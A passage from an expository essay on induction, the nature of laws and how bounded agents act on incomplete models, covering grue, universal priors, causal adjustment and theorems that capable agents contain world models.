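for each *t* from 1 upwards. A thousand successes eliminate every rival with *t* below 1,000. The survivors have a total weight of ½ × 1/1,000, so the law is now favoured by 1,000 to 1. This is real progress, and the agent made it by observing.

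But the agent also has to predict the next case. The rival with *t* = 1,000 predicts that it will fail. The law's odds against this rival are about a million to one, the same as at the outset, because both hypotheses predicted every success so far. Suppose another agent had started with 45% on the law, 45% on Laplace's alternative and 10% on this rival. After the same thousand successes, Laplace's alternative has almost no probability left, so this agent gives the next case a probability of about 10/55, or 18%, of failing.

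The assumption that Hume could not justify has therefore become a prior. Bayesian theory adds a guarantee for agents that already have a suitable prior. Hutter shows that if the law is true and the agent gives it a prior probability of *w*, the probabilities that the agent assigns to failures of the law sum to at most ln(1/*w*) over the whole future. For a prior of 1%, this bound is about 4.6, whereas for Laplace's agent the sum has no limit.

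### Green and grue

Which hypothesis is simpler depends on the language used to state it, as the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955. This is a problem for an agent that hopes to justify its prior by simplicity because "all cases conform" is shorter than "the first thousand conform and later ones do not". Call something *grue* if it is green and first observed before 2030, or blue and not observed before 2030. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colours for any emerald not observed before 2030.

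Whether "grue" or "green" needs a date in its definition depends on which words a speaker starts with. "Grue" looks more complicated to us because we define it using a date. But people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if first observed before 2030 and otherwise green, would need a date to define "green": grue if first observed before 2030 and otherwise bleen.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) applies this to the universal mixture. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a "gruesome" language with different basic operations, it is longer. If the difference is 20 bits in each language, then after ten zeros an agent using the ordinary language favours another zero by about a million to one, and an agent using the gruesome language favours a one by the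 same margin.

Goodman's own answer was that we should trust the words people have successfully used in past predictions. This favours "green" over "grue", but it relies on past success as a guide to the future, which is what Hume questioned.

A bounded agent also has a practical reason to prefer "green" to "grue". An agent with eyes like ours can tell that an emerald is green by looking, but to tell whether it is grue, it also needs to know when someone first observed it. This practical advantage does not show that emeralds will stay green.

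### Does the choice of language wash out?

Defenders of the universal mixture reply that the language matters only for a while. Any universal machine can run programs written for another if it first reads a translator of some fixed length *c*. The two machines' mixtures therefore satisfy

$$M_U(x) \ge 2^{-c} M_V(x)$$

for every string *x*, so using machine *U* instead of *V* costs at most *c* extra bits of loss in total. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, conclude that the choice is an issue only for short sequences.

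The length of a law depends on the language used to state it. An agent that always predicts the more probable symbol loses at least one bit with each mistake, so if a law takes 30 bits to state in the agent's language, the agent makes at most 30 mistakes before it gets everything right. If a program that translates between that language and another takes 1,000 bits, an agent using the other language could make up to 1,030 mistakes. Hutter regards a translator length of 100 bits as reasonable, and perhaps even 2³⁰ bits. At 2³⁰ bits, an agent that made one prediction a second could in the worst case be wrong for 34 years.

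Rathmanner and Hutter grant that for any short sequence and any continuation, some machine predicts that continuation. They suggest giving the agent all existing scientific knowledge before it starts, so that its data are never short. This helps against any machine chosen in advance. But all of that knowledge is a finite string, and some other machine would predict a grue-like continuation of it.

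The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argued in 2016 that the mixture does not justify a preference for simplicity. On his analysis, an agent that uses the mixture assumes that the data come from a source that a computer could at least approximate. This is a substantive assumption about the world, and describing it as a preference for simplicity does not make it more likely to be true.

An agent that acts may never gather the evidence it needs to correct a bad choice of language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes choices of language that make AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, expect disaster if it ever departs from some fixed way of behaving. If that behaviour brings tolerable rewards, the agent never tries anything else and so never discovers its mistake, like a tribe that never skips the morning ritual it believes makes the sun rise.

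Neth's dilemma concerns agents that only predict. Defenders of the mixture answer the worry about language by saying that all universal mixtures converge. They answer the worry that nobody can compute the mixture by saying that we can approximate it. Neth argues that they cannot give both answers:

1. Two agents are sure to converge (with probability 1) if they agree about which events have zero probability. All universal mixtures do.
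2. An approximation that someone can actually use has to be computable.
3. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prior gives zero probability to some computable sequence, namely the one that always does what the prior considers less likely.
4. Two approximations may rule out different sequences. They are then not sure to converge, and further evidence may even drive them towards complete disagreement.

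For example, suppose one agent is certain that a sequence comes from a fair coin, while another gives half its belief to the coin and half to "all zeros". After ten zeros, the second agent is 99.9% sure that only zeros will follow. The first gives this no chance, however many zeros it sees. The second agent is in the same position as Hintikka's, and the first is in the same position as Laplace's.

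One could reply that an agent's real beliefs are those of the mixture, and that the approximation is just a tool for calculating them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have beliefs it cannot compute. One could also admit only approximations that agree about what is impossible. These would converge, but all of them would rule out some computable patterns in advance, which the mixture was supposed to avoid.

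Neth's argument shows that convergence is not guaranteed, but it leaves open how often sensible approximations diverge. The conclusion still matters for a bounded agent, which cannot have a prior that is open to every pattern and so has to bet that the world lacks some of them.

### Do laws govern?

So far, "law" has meant a true general statement. Many philosophers think laws are more than this, and that the difference affects what we may infer.

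On one view, laws govern what happens. David Armstrong held that a law is a relation of necessity between properties, so that having mass makes bodies attract one another. Tim Maudlin treats laws as basic features of the world that need no further analysis. If such laws exist, they explain why every observed case has conformed to them, which would otherwise be an enormous coincidence. The agent can then infer the law as the best explanation and expect unobserved cases to conform too.

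Helen Beebee has objected that a necessity that lasts only until tomorrow would explain the observations just as well as a lasting one. So the agent has to consider lasting necessities more probable than temporary ones before it looks at the evidence. The rivals that fail after *t* cases raise the same problem, so appealing to governing laws does not remove the need for a prior.

### Laws as the best summary

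David Lewis thought that laws describe the world rather than govern it. In his picture, the world is a vast mosaic of particular facts, and no part constrains any other. Different sets of true statements could describe the whole mosaic, some simple but uninformative, others informative but long. For Lewis, the laws are the regularities in the set that best balances simplicity and strength (how informative the set is).

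The balance again depends on language, because with a suitably invented word, one short sentence could describe the entire mosaic. Lewis therefore allowed only words for "perfectly natural" properties, a rule that would presumably exclude "grue". Sider points out in *Accept no substitutes* that the theory remains only an outline until someone specifies how to measure simplicity, strength and the balance between them.

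An agent cannot use Lewis's account of laws to justify beliefs about unobserved regions. On this account, whether a statement is a law depends on all the facts, including those the agent has not observed, so the agent must already have beliefs about the unobserved regions before it can call anything a law. A defender can reply that this is true of any universal statement, and that Lewis was explaining what laws are, not trying to solve Hume's problem of induction.

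*Best Systems in Lawless Worlds* (Meyer, 2025) raises the related problem that Lewis's account yields laws even for worlds that have none to discover, which suggests that the account is incomplete. For example, if a world consisted only of a long series of random coin flips, some summary of it would be better than all the others, but learning it from the first half of the series would not help an agent predict individual flips in the second half.

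Supporters of Lewis's account often claim that it fits scientific practice better than its rivals do. Bielińska (2026) re-examines this claim in *Is the Best System Account of laws of nature really compatible with scientific practice?* Ned Hall's example of the "phony constant" shows why one might doubt it. Hall imagines interleaving the digits of every particle's position, mass and charge at one moment to make a single number, so that 0.123 and 0.456, for instance, become 0.142536. Together with deterministic laws of motion, this number would fix the entire history of the universe. Few summaries could be more efficient, yet no physicist would call it a law. Lewis could answer that only regularities count as laws, but Jaag and Loew, in *Making best systems best for us*, object that this does not explain why scientists should care more about regularities than about other efficient summaries.

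### Summaries for limited users

Jaag and Loew's own explanation is that scientists look for laws that limited agents can use. Such agents have incomplete and slightly inaccurate information, can store and process only so much, and want to save effort. Nobody could measure or use the phony constant. A list of every fact would be too long to store or search. A few equations are much better, because an agent can combine them with a rough description of a rock on a desk to predict what the rock will do.

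This also explains why laws cover situations that never occur. An agent that does not know the world's exact state needs equations that work for a wide range of states, most of which are not the actual one.

Dorst, in *Toward a Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature*, makes the point with a maze. A stranger offers to sell a lost traveller one of four things:

- the total number of left and right turns on the way out
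- directions that depend on what is on the opposite side of the maze
- directions that depend on the distance from the centre
- directions that depend on the traveller's surroundings.

Someone looking down on the maze could use any of them, but the traveller inside it should buy the last. Dorst infers that useful laws should need only local, present information. If force equalled mass times acceleration times the number of particles in the universe, nobody could apply the law, because nobody could count the particles. Newton's law of gravitation does apply to every body in the universe, but distant ones have so little effect that an agent can ignore them.

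Quantum mechanics is an apparent exception, because measurements on particles far apart can be correlated in a way that no local theory can explain. Dorst replies that we cannot always get everything we want from a law, and that these effects are too fragile to affect most predictions.

Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender proposed a related change in 2009. They dropped Lewis's natural properties and let each science choose its own basic kinds, so that ecology and physics can each have their own best summary. "All emeralds are grue" could then become a law for people who speak of grue, but only if it is true. If emeralds first observed after 2030 are green, it is false in every language. The choice of kinds affects which truths count as laws and which guesses an agent finds natural.

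These accounts give a bounded agent good reasons to look for short, local, widely applicable laws, but less reason to expect such laws to hold in places it will never visit. A summary could be extremely useful where the agent is and still fail elsewhere. Dorst suggests that remote regions may matter anyway, because if our principles failed in the early universe, they might be subtly wrong here as well. But he also says that whether nature contains any laws of the useful kind depends on what nature is like.

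### A patchwork of laws

Cartwright (1994), in *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws*, accepts that our best laws may be true but denies that we have reason to think they hold everywhere. She borrows an example from Otto Neurath, in which the wind carries off a thousand-dollar bill in a Vienna square. Physicists cannot predict where it will land. Most people would say that the laws of mechanics still determine its path, and that the calculation is too complicated. Cartwright replies that the successes of mechanics come from situations that physicists can model accurately, so they show only that the theory is true in its domain, which may not include every situation.

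Cartwright rejects the argument that wind must exert forces because it consists of particles, and particles exert forces. She thinks this assumes what it is meant to prove. We would have good reason to believe that wind exerts forces if we had a model of it that assigned forces by systematic rules and predicted the right motion. Aeroplanes do not support the argument either, because engineers build them to fit the models that work. Likewise, a battery works only while its casing shields it, and a hospital needs a metal room to measure the faint magnetic fields that reveal a stroke.

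Cartwright also does not accept that only a universal law could explain a theory's success. She writes, "Theories are successful where they are successful, and that's that." But she accepts that forces have a stable tendency to accelerate things, even where other causes interfere. An agent can use this knowledge in new situations, but it cannot assume that forces are the only causes there.

To put Cartwright's view in terms of priors, suppose an agent gives 1% to a universal law, 1% to a patchwork in which the law holds here and has an independent 50% chance of holding in each other region, and 98% to Laplace's alternative. After a thousand local successes, the universal law and the patchwork each have a probability of about 48%. Further local successes will bring both closer to 50% but never make one more probable than the other. If the agent then checks one case in each of ten distant regions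 and the law holds in all of them, the universal law becomes about 1,000 times as probable as the patchwork.

To learn whether a law holds everywhere, an agent should test it in varied places rather than repeat the same test. Astronomers do this when they check that distant pairs of stars orbit each other as gravitational theory predicts. But Cartwright's regions differ in the kind of situation they contain as well as in location. A windy square on Earth may be a harder test of mechanics than a pair of stars a thousand light years away, because a simple model fits the stars but not the square.

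Hoefer, in *For Fundamentalism*, defends the belief in laws that hold for all physical events and disputes Cartwright's claim that the evidence for them is weak. Lipton, discussing Cartwright's argument, notes that there could be a complete set of laws that we may never know, even though we have failed to model many real situations. But he adds that the long history of failure suggests there is no such set.

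That history is weaker evidence than it seems, because bounded agents would fail in this way whether or not the world's laws were universal. The Game of Life obeys one rule everywhere, but an observer with too little time to apply it would still rely on separate rules of thumb for blocks, gliders and collisions, and would have no model at all for many crowded boards. To that observer, its science would look like a patchwork. A patchwork of models is therefore evidence for a patchwork of laws only to the extent that we would have expected to do better if the laws were universal.

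Lipton reports two practical lessons that Cartwright draws for agents in a patchy world. To change something, we can often build a situation to which known laws apply, as engineers do with aeroplanes. To understand what happens outside such situations, we should use methods suited to those cases instead of trying to extend the laws of physics. Both lessons are also good advice for an agent in a world that is fully lawful but that it cannot compute.

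## How can an incomplete model guide action?

An agent has to act even when it cannot compute a complete model of its world. It can often choose well with a small part of the true model, provided that part is relevant to the choice. How much it can leave out depends on how many kinds of choice it will face and how much conditions will change between them.

### Laws that exclude options

Suppose an inventor offers to sell a sealed box that will supply 100 watts of electricity forever without fuel. The buyer has no causal model of the machinery inside. But energy is conserved, so any energy that leaves the box must have entered it or been stored there at the start, and every store runs out. The buyer can therefore reject the box without opening it, along with every other design for the same purpose.

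The law also helps the buyer judge a demonstration. The box would deliver 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. A good lithium battery stores about 0.25 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so 10 kilograms of battery could run the box for a day, but a month would take nearly 290 kilograms. If a 10-kilogram box ran for a month, the buyer should look for a denser fuel or a hidden supply before doubting the law.

When an agent uses conservation of energy to rule out an option, the main risk is overlooking a source of energy. In the 1760s the London jeweller James Cox built a clock that never needed winding by hand. Changes in air pressure wound it, so it did not violate conservation of energy. The agent therefore has to know what energy enters and leaves the system, but it can ignore how the parts inside are arranged.

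The agent needs the law to hold only for this box, just as Carnap's engineer needed a law to hold only for the next bridge. But the agent cannot use a law of this kind to choose among the remaining options. Conservation of energy, for example, permits both good generators and useless ones.

### Knowing only the causes of treatment

An agent usually needs some causal knowledge to choose between permitted options, but it may not need much. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. Doctors gave a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

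| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

Within each group, treated patients had a recovery rate 10 percentage points higher than untreated ones. The drug looks harmful overall, with 50% of treated patients recovering compared with 70% of untreated ones, because most of the treated patients were severely ill to begin with.

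The hospital wants to know what would happen if it gave the drug to everyone, or to no one. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, state the general rule for such calculations. A causal model's probabilities are a product with one factor per variable, and an intervention deletes the factor for the variable that it sets. Here the deleted factor is the doctors' habit of treating severe cases more often. What remains is

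$$P(\text{recovery} \mid do(\text{drug})) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{drug}, s),$$

where *s* is severe or mild. With the drug, this gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 65%. Without it, the figure is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 55%.

The hospital only had to know which factors directly influenced who got the drug to get this answer. It did not need to know why some patients were more severely ill, what else affects recovery, or how the drug works. If it had recorded ten variables, the nine other than the drug could form about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ causal graphs, and the hospital would not need to find the right one. Adjusting for the direct causes of an action is enough because, among patients with the same values for those causes, anything else that affects who gets the drug is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it.

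Each group must contain both treated and untreated patients. If every severe case had received the drug, the records would not show how severe cases fare without it. The groups must also be large enough, which is harder to achieve when doctors take more facts into account, for the same reason that independence tests weaken as they hold more variables fixed. Finally, the hospital must not adjust for consequences of the treatment. If the drug works by lowering fever, comparing patients who had the same fever afterwards would hide the benefit.

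A hidden cause of both treatment and recovery would make the result wrong. Suppose the drug does nothing, but doctors prefer to give it to patients who are otherwise strong, and they don't record who is strong. In each severity group, three quarters of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones are strong. With or without the drug, 50% of strong patients and 10% of frail ones recover from severe illness, while 100% of strong patients and 60% of frail ones recover from mild illness. Among the treated severe cases, 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40% recover, and the other three groups also match the table exactly. Yet 60% of patients would recover whether the hospital treated everyone or no one. More records of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, but a trial that assigned the drug by coin flip would.

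### Leaving out what does not affect the choice

The hospital ignored most of what affects its patients. The statistician Savage recognised that every application of his theory of choice must also leave things out. He called a simplified description of a decision a *small world*. Each possible state of a small world combines many states of the full world, whose differences the agent hopes will not matter.

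In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it straight into the bowl, which risks spoiling the rest, or into a saucer first. Suppose each egg in the omelette is worth 1 point, washing the saucer subtracts 0.25, and the sixth egg has a 3% chance of being rotten. Using the bowl is worth 0.97 × 6 = 5.82 points on average, and using the saucer is worth 5.72, so the cook should use the bowl.

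This small world leaves out the possibility of visitors. If there is an even chance that hungry guests will arrive, and having nothing to give them would take off another 10 points, the value of using the bowl falls to 5.67 and the saucer becomes the better choice. But the colour of the bowl makes no difference. The cook seems to need the larger problem to find out which details the smaller one can omit. Savage did not think anyone could state complete rules for choosing a small world, and left the choice to judgement and experience.

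Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, have made part of this idea precise. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should judge its model by the evaluations it supports instead of by how closely it predicts the next state. To evaluate a policy π from a state *s*, an agent can use the update

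$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big],$$

where *A* is the action that the policy selects, *r* is the immediate reward, *S′* is the next state according to the model, *v* is an estimate of how valuable each state is, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions *v* if they give the same result in every state for every combination of the two.

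For example, suppose an action takes a robot to room A, B or C with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the rooms are worth 10, 5 and 0. The action is worth 5 on average. The robot has memory only for a crude model that gives one room a 90% chance and each of the others 5%. The models that give A or C the 90% chance fit the robot's experience best, but they put the action's value at 9.25 and 0.75 respectively. The model that gives B the 90% chance predicts the robot's destination less well but gives the action itsexact value of 5. Grimm and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. An agent that chooses the model that best fits its observations may therefore reject one that would have given it the correct value.

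As an agent's purposes multiply, fewer inaccurate models serve them all, and eventually none do. If the robot also had to know the chance of reaching room A, the model that favours B would give 5% instead of 40%, and only the true probabilities would meet both requirements. In a world with 100 states and four actions, a model of the transitions has 39,600 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues derive a bound showing that value equivalence for four sufficiently different policies and 20 sufficiently different functions leaves at most 32,000 of them free. With 100 such functions, none are free. A value-equivalent model is therefore safe only for the purposes the agent built it for.

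Like Kwisthout and colleagues, Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, criticises the assumption that a limited mind approximates an unbounded agent's solution. Davis argues that a bounded agent should choose how it represents the problem and how it calculates together, because the representation affects which methods of calculation are efficient.

### Simplified plans in mazes

People seem to simplify problems in this way when they plan. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021), 161 people each moved a dot to a goal in 12 on-screen mazes. Every maze had a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven blue obstacles. Participants could see the whole maze, so any simplification came from them. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle.

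Ho and colleagues compared the ratings with those of an ideal planner that represents only some of the obstacles. The planner finds the best route on its simplified map and then follows it in the real maze. The value of including a set of obstacles *c* is

$$\text{value}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|,$$

where π_c is the plan made with those obstacles, *U* is how well it does in the real maze (minus one for each step), and |*c*| is the number of obstacles included. An obstacle is therefore worth representing if ignoring it would cost more than one step.

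Ho and colleagues computed this value for all 128 subsets of the seven obstacles in each maze. Participants were generally more aware of the obstacles that the ideal planner was likely to include. The model's predictions and the average awareness ratings were strongly associated when the researchers split the 84 obstacles at the midpoint of each scale (effect size 0.52). Chance alone would produce an association at least this strong about two times in a million.

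To test whether people simply remember the obstacles they pass, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles lay far from the best route but mattered to the plan, for instance because they blocked an otherwise good alternative. The obstacles disappeared before participants started moving. Afterwards, 78 people saw pairs of possible obstacles and picked the one they thought had been in the maze. Their accuracy and confidence both followed the ideal planner's predictions.

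Two more groups took the same memory test without having planned. In one, 88 people looked at the mazes for as long as the original participants had, while doing an unrelated task. In the other, 80 people followed markers along the original participants' routes. Memory from looking and moving did not fully explain the planners' answers. In a further version, people had to hover over hidden obstacles with the mouse to reveal them, and they hovered more often and for longer over the obstacles that the model included. Across nine measures, the model remained a significant predictor when Ho and colleagues added ten alternative explanations, such as an obstacle's distance from the route.

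These results are good evidence that people leave out irrelevant details, but they do not explain how people know what is irrelevant. Working through 128 simplified mazes takes far more effort than planning once in the full maze, and Ho and colleagues do not claim that anyone does it. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that takes less computation. The planner starts to simulate a route with very little on its map, looks at the area where the simulation is heading, and adds an object only when the simulation is about to need it. The model stores only a small subset of the objects and still makes useful predictions. This partly answers Savage's difficulty, because the planner finds the relevant details while simulating the plan. It works less well for details like the cook's guests, which are nowhere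 near the bowl.

### When the models disagree

An agent may know what matters to its choice and still have several models that recommend different acts. Suppose the hospital cannot tell whether the drug helps, as the adjusted figures suggest, or does nothing, as the model with hidden strength implies. It also knows that the drug seriously harms 4% of those who take it, and it counts one harm as cancelling one recovery. For the next 1,000 patients, the expected recoveries minus harms are:

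| Act | If the drug helps | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 610 | 560 |
| Treat a random half | 580 | 580 |
| Treat no one | 550 | 600 |

An agent can choose an act that does tolerably under every model. Treating half guarantees 580, while the other acts could lead to 560 or 550. Treating half also has the smallest worst-case regret, falling at most 30 short of the best act, compared with 40 for treating everyone and 60 for treating no one.

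Treating half is cautious, but it usually lowers the average result. If the hospital gives the helpful model a probability *p*, the average is 560 + 50*p* for treating everyone and 600 − 50*p* for treating no one. The larger of these exceeds the 580 for treating half unless *p* is 0.4, when all three are equal. So a hospital that trusted its probability and cared only about the average would never have a reason to prefer treating half. Treating half makes more sense for an agent that has no such probability, or that would mind a loss more than it would welcome an equal gain.

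The hospital could also test the models first. Suppose *p* is 0.4. The hospital treats a random half of the first 200 patients, then treats all or none of the remaining 800, depending on which model's predictions were closer. With 100 patients in each group, it will identify the right model about 77% of the time. This plan yields about 590 on average, 10 more than any act in the table. If the hospital knew the right model from the start, the average would be 604, so no test could add more than 24. Random assignment also lets the hospital measure the drug's effect even if both models are wrong.

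The trial is useful only if the hospital can still change its plan afterwards. If the manufacturer offers a discount for committing in advance to treat everyone, the hospital should accept only if the discount is worth more than the ten recoveries it would give up. An agent that expects to learn something therefore has a reason to keep its options open. Some tests themselves remove options, as the heating experiment did when it burned down the house.

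*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) extends this reasoning to a series of decisions. The agent keeps a joint belief about the state of the world and the set of conditions it is in, and treats a change of conditions as an intervention on a causal model. The paper proves that, for a fixed number of steps, the graph of the best plan's value against the belief is made of flat pieces that together bend upwards. In the hospital's case, which is the simplest example, the best average falls in a straight line from 600 at *p* = 0 to 580 at *p* = 0.4, then rises in another to 610 at *p* = 1. Because the graph bends upwards, evidence that moves the belief towards either end raises the value on average. Planning methods can also use the flat pieces. The agent still needs a list of possible conditions that includes the true one.

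### How much must an agent know when conditions change?

The hospital's knowledge will still be useful after some changes. If 80% of next year's patients are severely ill, the hospital can use the same recovery rates to predict that 50% will recover with the drug and 40% without it. If a new strain of the disease responds differently to the drug, those rates no longer apply, and the hospital needs to know more about how the drug works.

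Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must know to cope with changes in its environment. Their agent makes one decision, using whatever it can observe, and its reward depends on the decision and the environment. Someone may intervene on any variable in the environment, for example by fixing its value or shifting it by a set amount, or may choose at random among several such interventions. The agent knows what the change is but cannot practise under the new conditions. They prove that if the agent still makes the best decision after every such change, the whole causal model of everything that influences its reward, both the graph and the probabilities, can be worked out from its decisions.

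The proof finds the point at which the agent switches its bet. Suppose an agent bets on whether the tenant's grass will be wet or dry, and a correct bet pays the same either way. The tenant announces that the sprinkler will be switched on with probability *q*, and that otherwise a cover will keep the grass dry. The grass will be wet with probability 0.854*q*, so the best bet changes from "dry" to "wet" when *q* passes 0.585. An observer who sees the agent switch there can calculate that P(wet | do(on)) is 0.5/0.585, or about 0.85. An agent that mistakenly used 0.81, the probability of wet grass when it merely *sees* the sprinkler running, would switch at 0.61 instead.

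These two agents bet differently only when *q* is between about 0.59 and 0.61, where the wrong bet reduces the chance of winning by at most 5 percentage points. An agent that does not have to be perfect can therefore make some causal mistakes. Richens and Everitt show that when regret is small, the possible error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and the recovered graph may lack weak arrows. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can keep its regret low after any of these changes.

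*Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an informal version of the argument. To control an outcome despite disturbances, an agent must know how the outcome's direct causes affect it. But disturbances can also affect those causes, so the agent must know what influences them too, and so on back through the causal graph.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who assesses patients' risks and moves to a ward where everyone has received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor cannot experiment with random decisions, so they must know how the treatment affects diseases, how the diseases cause symptoms, and what the side effects are. This is far more than the hospital needed to know to decide about one drug for one population, because the theorem requires the agent to cope with interventions on every variable. Richens and Everitt expect that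 coping with fewer changes requires only part of the causal model.

They also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which is true of a weather forecast but not of most actions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a similar result without this assumption. Their example is a factory robot that moves around and alters the products it handles.

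### How much must an agent know to pursue many goals?

Conditions may also stay the same while the agent's goals change. Richens and Everitt studied this case with David Abel and Alexis Bellot in *General agents contain world models*. Each goal given to the agent is either a sequence of steps, such as "reach the workshop, then pick up the wrench, then return", or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

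Suppose such an agent can handle every goal up to depth *n*, and let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. An observer who knows only how the agent responds to goals can then construct an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 50, the denominator is 49 × 0.9 = 44.1. If the true probability is 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/44.1), or about 0.11. If the true probability is 0.01, the error is at most √(0.0198/44.1), or about 0.02. That is twice the probability, so the agent may treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. The theorem does not guarantee here that the agent has learned of any event with a probability below about 4%. To reduce the maximum error for the 1% event to 0.01 at the same failure rate, the agent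 would have to handle goals of depth 221.

Rare events can do the most harm, but this theorem's standard measures only whether the agent achieves its goal, not how bad its failures are. An agent could meet that standard while knowing nothing about a 1% chance of fire.

The observer makes the estimate by offering the agent bets. Suppose pushing a stiff door opens it 35% of the time. The agent chooses between two goals, which are to press a left button and then open the door at most *k* times in 20 pushes, or to press a right button and then open it more than *k* times in 20 pushes. The door opens at most six times with probability 0.42 and at most seven times with probability 0.60. An ideal agent therefore presses the right button when *k* is 6 and the left when *k* is 7. From this switch, the observer can infer that the door opens about a third of the time. More pushes make the goal deeper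 and the estimate more precise.

The proof assumes that the world has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent can see the current state. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions and does not choose among them at random.

The theorem does not cover agents whose goals concern only the very next state. Such an agent only has to pick the action most likely to produce the state it wants. It would choose a door that opens 90% of the time over one that opens 60% of the time, and it would make the same choice if the figures were 20% and 10%. *General agents contain world models* proves that even perfect behaviour on such goals is not enough to infer bounds on any individual probability. Goals with repeated steps require the agent to compare, for example, the chance of one success with the chance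 of several failures in a row, and that comparison depends on the actual probabilities.

### Recent extensions and objections

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes some of these assumptions. Its result also covers an agent that chooses at random, provided the agent's failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two buttons would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door. Even below that limit, random choice weakens the guarantee. For a failure rate of 0.1, a depth of 51 and a true probability of 0.5, the maximum error rises from 0.11 to 0.19.

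Simpler goals are also enough. The original proof uses goals that combine a huge number of alternative sequences, whereas Cifuentes needs only two at a time. For example, the observer could ask an ideal agent to choose between one success and a run of failures. If the agent chooses a run of 21 failures over one success, but chooses one success over a run of 22, the chance of success must be between about 0.099 and 0.103.

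Cifuentes extends the result to agents that cannot see the whole state, but only for goals that refer to the hidden states themselves. An agent can therefore achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying world at all, as in the extreme case where every state looks the same to it. The result might also fail if speed mattered, because the best policy for the hidden-state goals is mostly to wander at random until the right situation comes up.

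No real agent reliably meets the same standard on every goal. *General agents contain world models* tested a weaker condition in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, but the observer could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), researchers trained a simulated two-jointed arm on only four goals and extracted an accurate model of how it moves. Agents that performed better also tended to encode more accurate models.

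A low average error does not guarantee that any particular probability is right. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent misses the performance standard on some set of goals, there is a false world model under which the same behaviour would have met that standard. An observer therefore cannot identify each probability from the agent's behaviour alone and needs additional external tests.

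Successfully extracting a model from an agent's behaviour does not show that the agent consults a model when it acts. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Richens and Everitt's theorem on changing conditions does not establish whether or how the agent represents the model internally. The observer must also know the agent's goal in advance, because the same behaviour can fit many pairs of goals and models. Someone who always carries an umbrella may expect rain and hate getting wet, or expect sun and want shade.

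The two kinds of flexibility also require different knowledge. An agent that pursues new goals in an unchanged world must know what its actions lead to, but *General agents contain world models* points out that it doesn't need to know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. For example, the barometer's fork and chain models would work equally well for this agent until somebody moved the needle.

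An agent with only one goal can act well on even less information. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much information about the world a policy contains if it is optimal for a single reward. This information is generally incomplete, because the same policy can be optimal in different worlds. If the drug helps every kind of patient and has no side effects or cost, the best policy is to give it to everyone, whether it raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points or by 30.

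## When does a simple rule beat a fuller model, and when does it fail?

A simple rule saves an agent memory, effort and experiments. It can also predict more accurately than a fuller model, even with unlimited computation, because it has less to estimate from the same data.

### A line and a curve

Suppose the tenant sows a new lawn and wants to predict its height in week 5 from measurements in weeks 1 to 4. The true heights for the five weeks are 4.6, 8.4, 11.4, 13.6 and 15.0 cm, so growth slows over time. The tenant's measurements have a typical error of 1 cm, and the first four are 5, 8, 12 and 13 cm. The tenant fits a straight line to them, and also a cubic curve, which can pass exactly through any four such points.

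| | Line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest miss on the four readings | 1.1 cm | 0 cm |
| Prediction for week 5 | 16.5 cm | 7 cm |
| Miss in week 5 | 1.5 cm | 8 cm |

The curve fits the readings perfectly and then predicts that the lawn will shrink by half. The reason is clear if we write each prediction as a sum of the readings *y*₁ to *y*₄:

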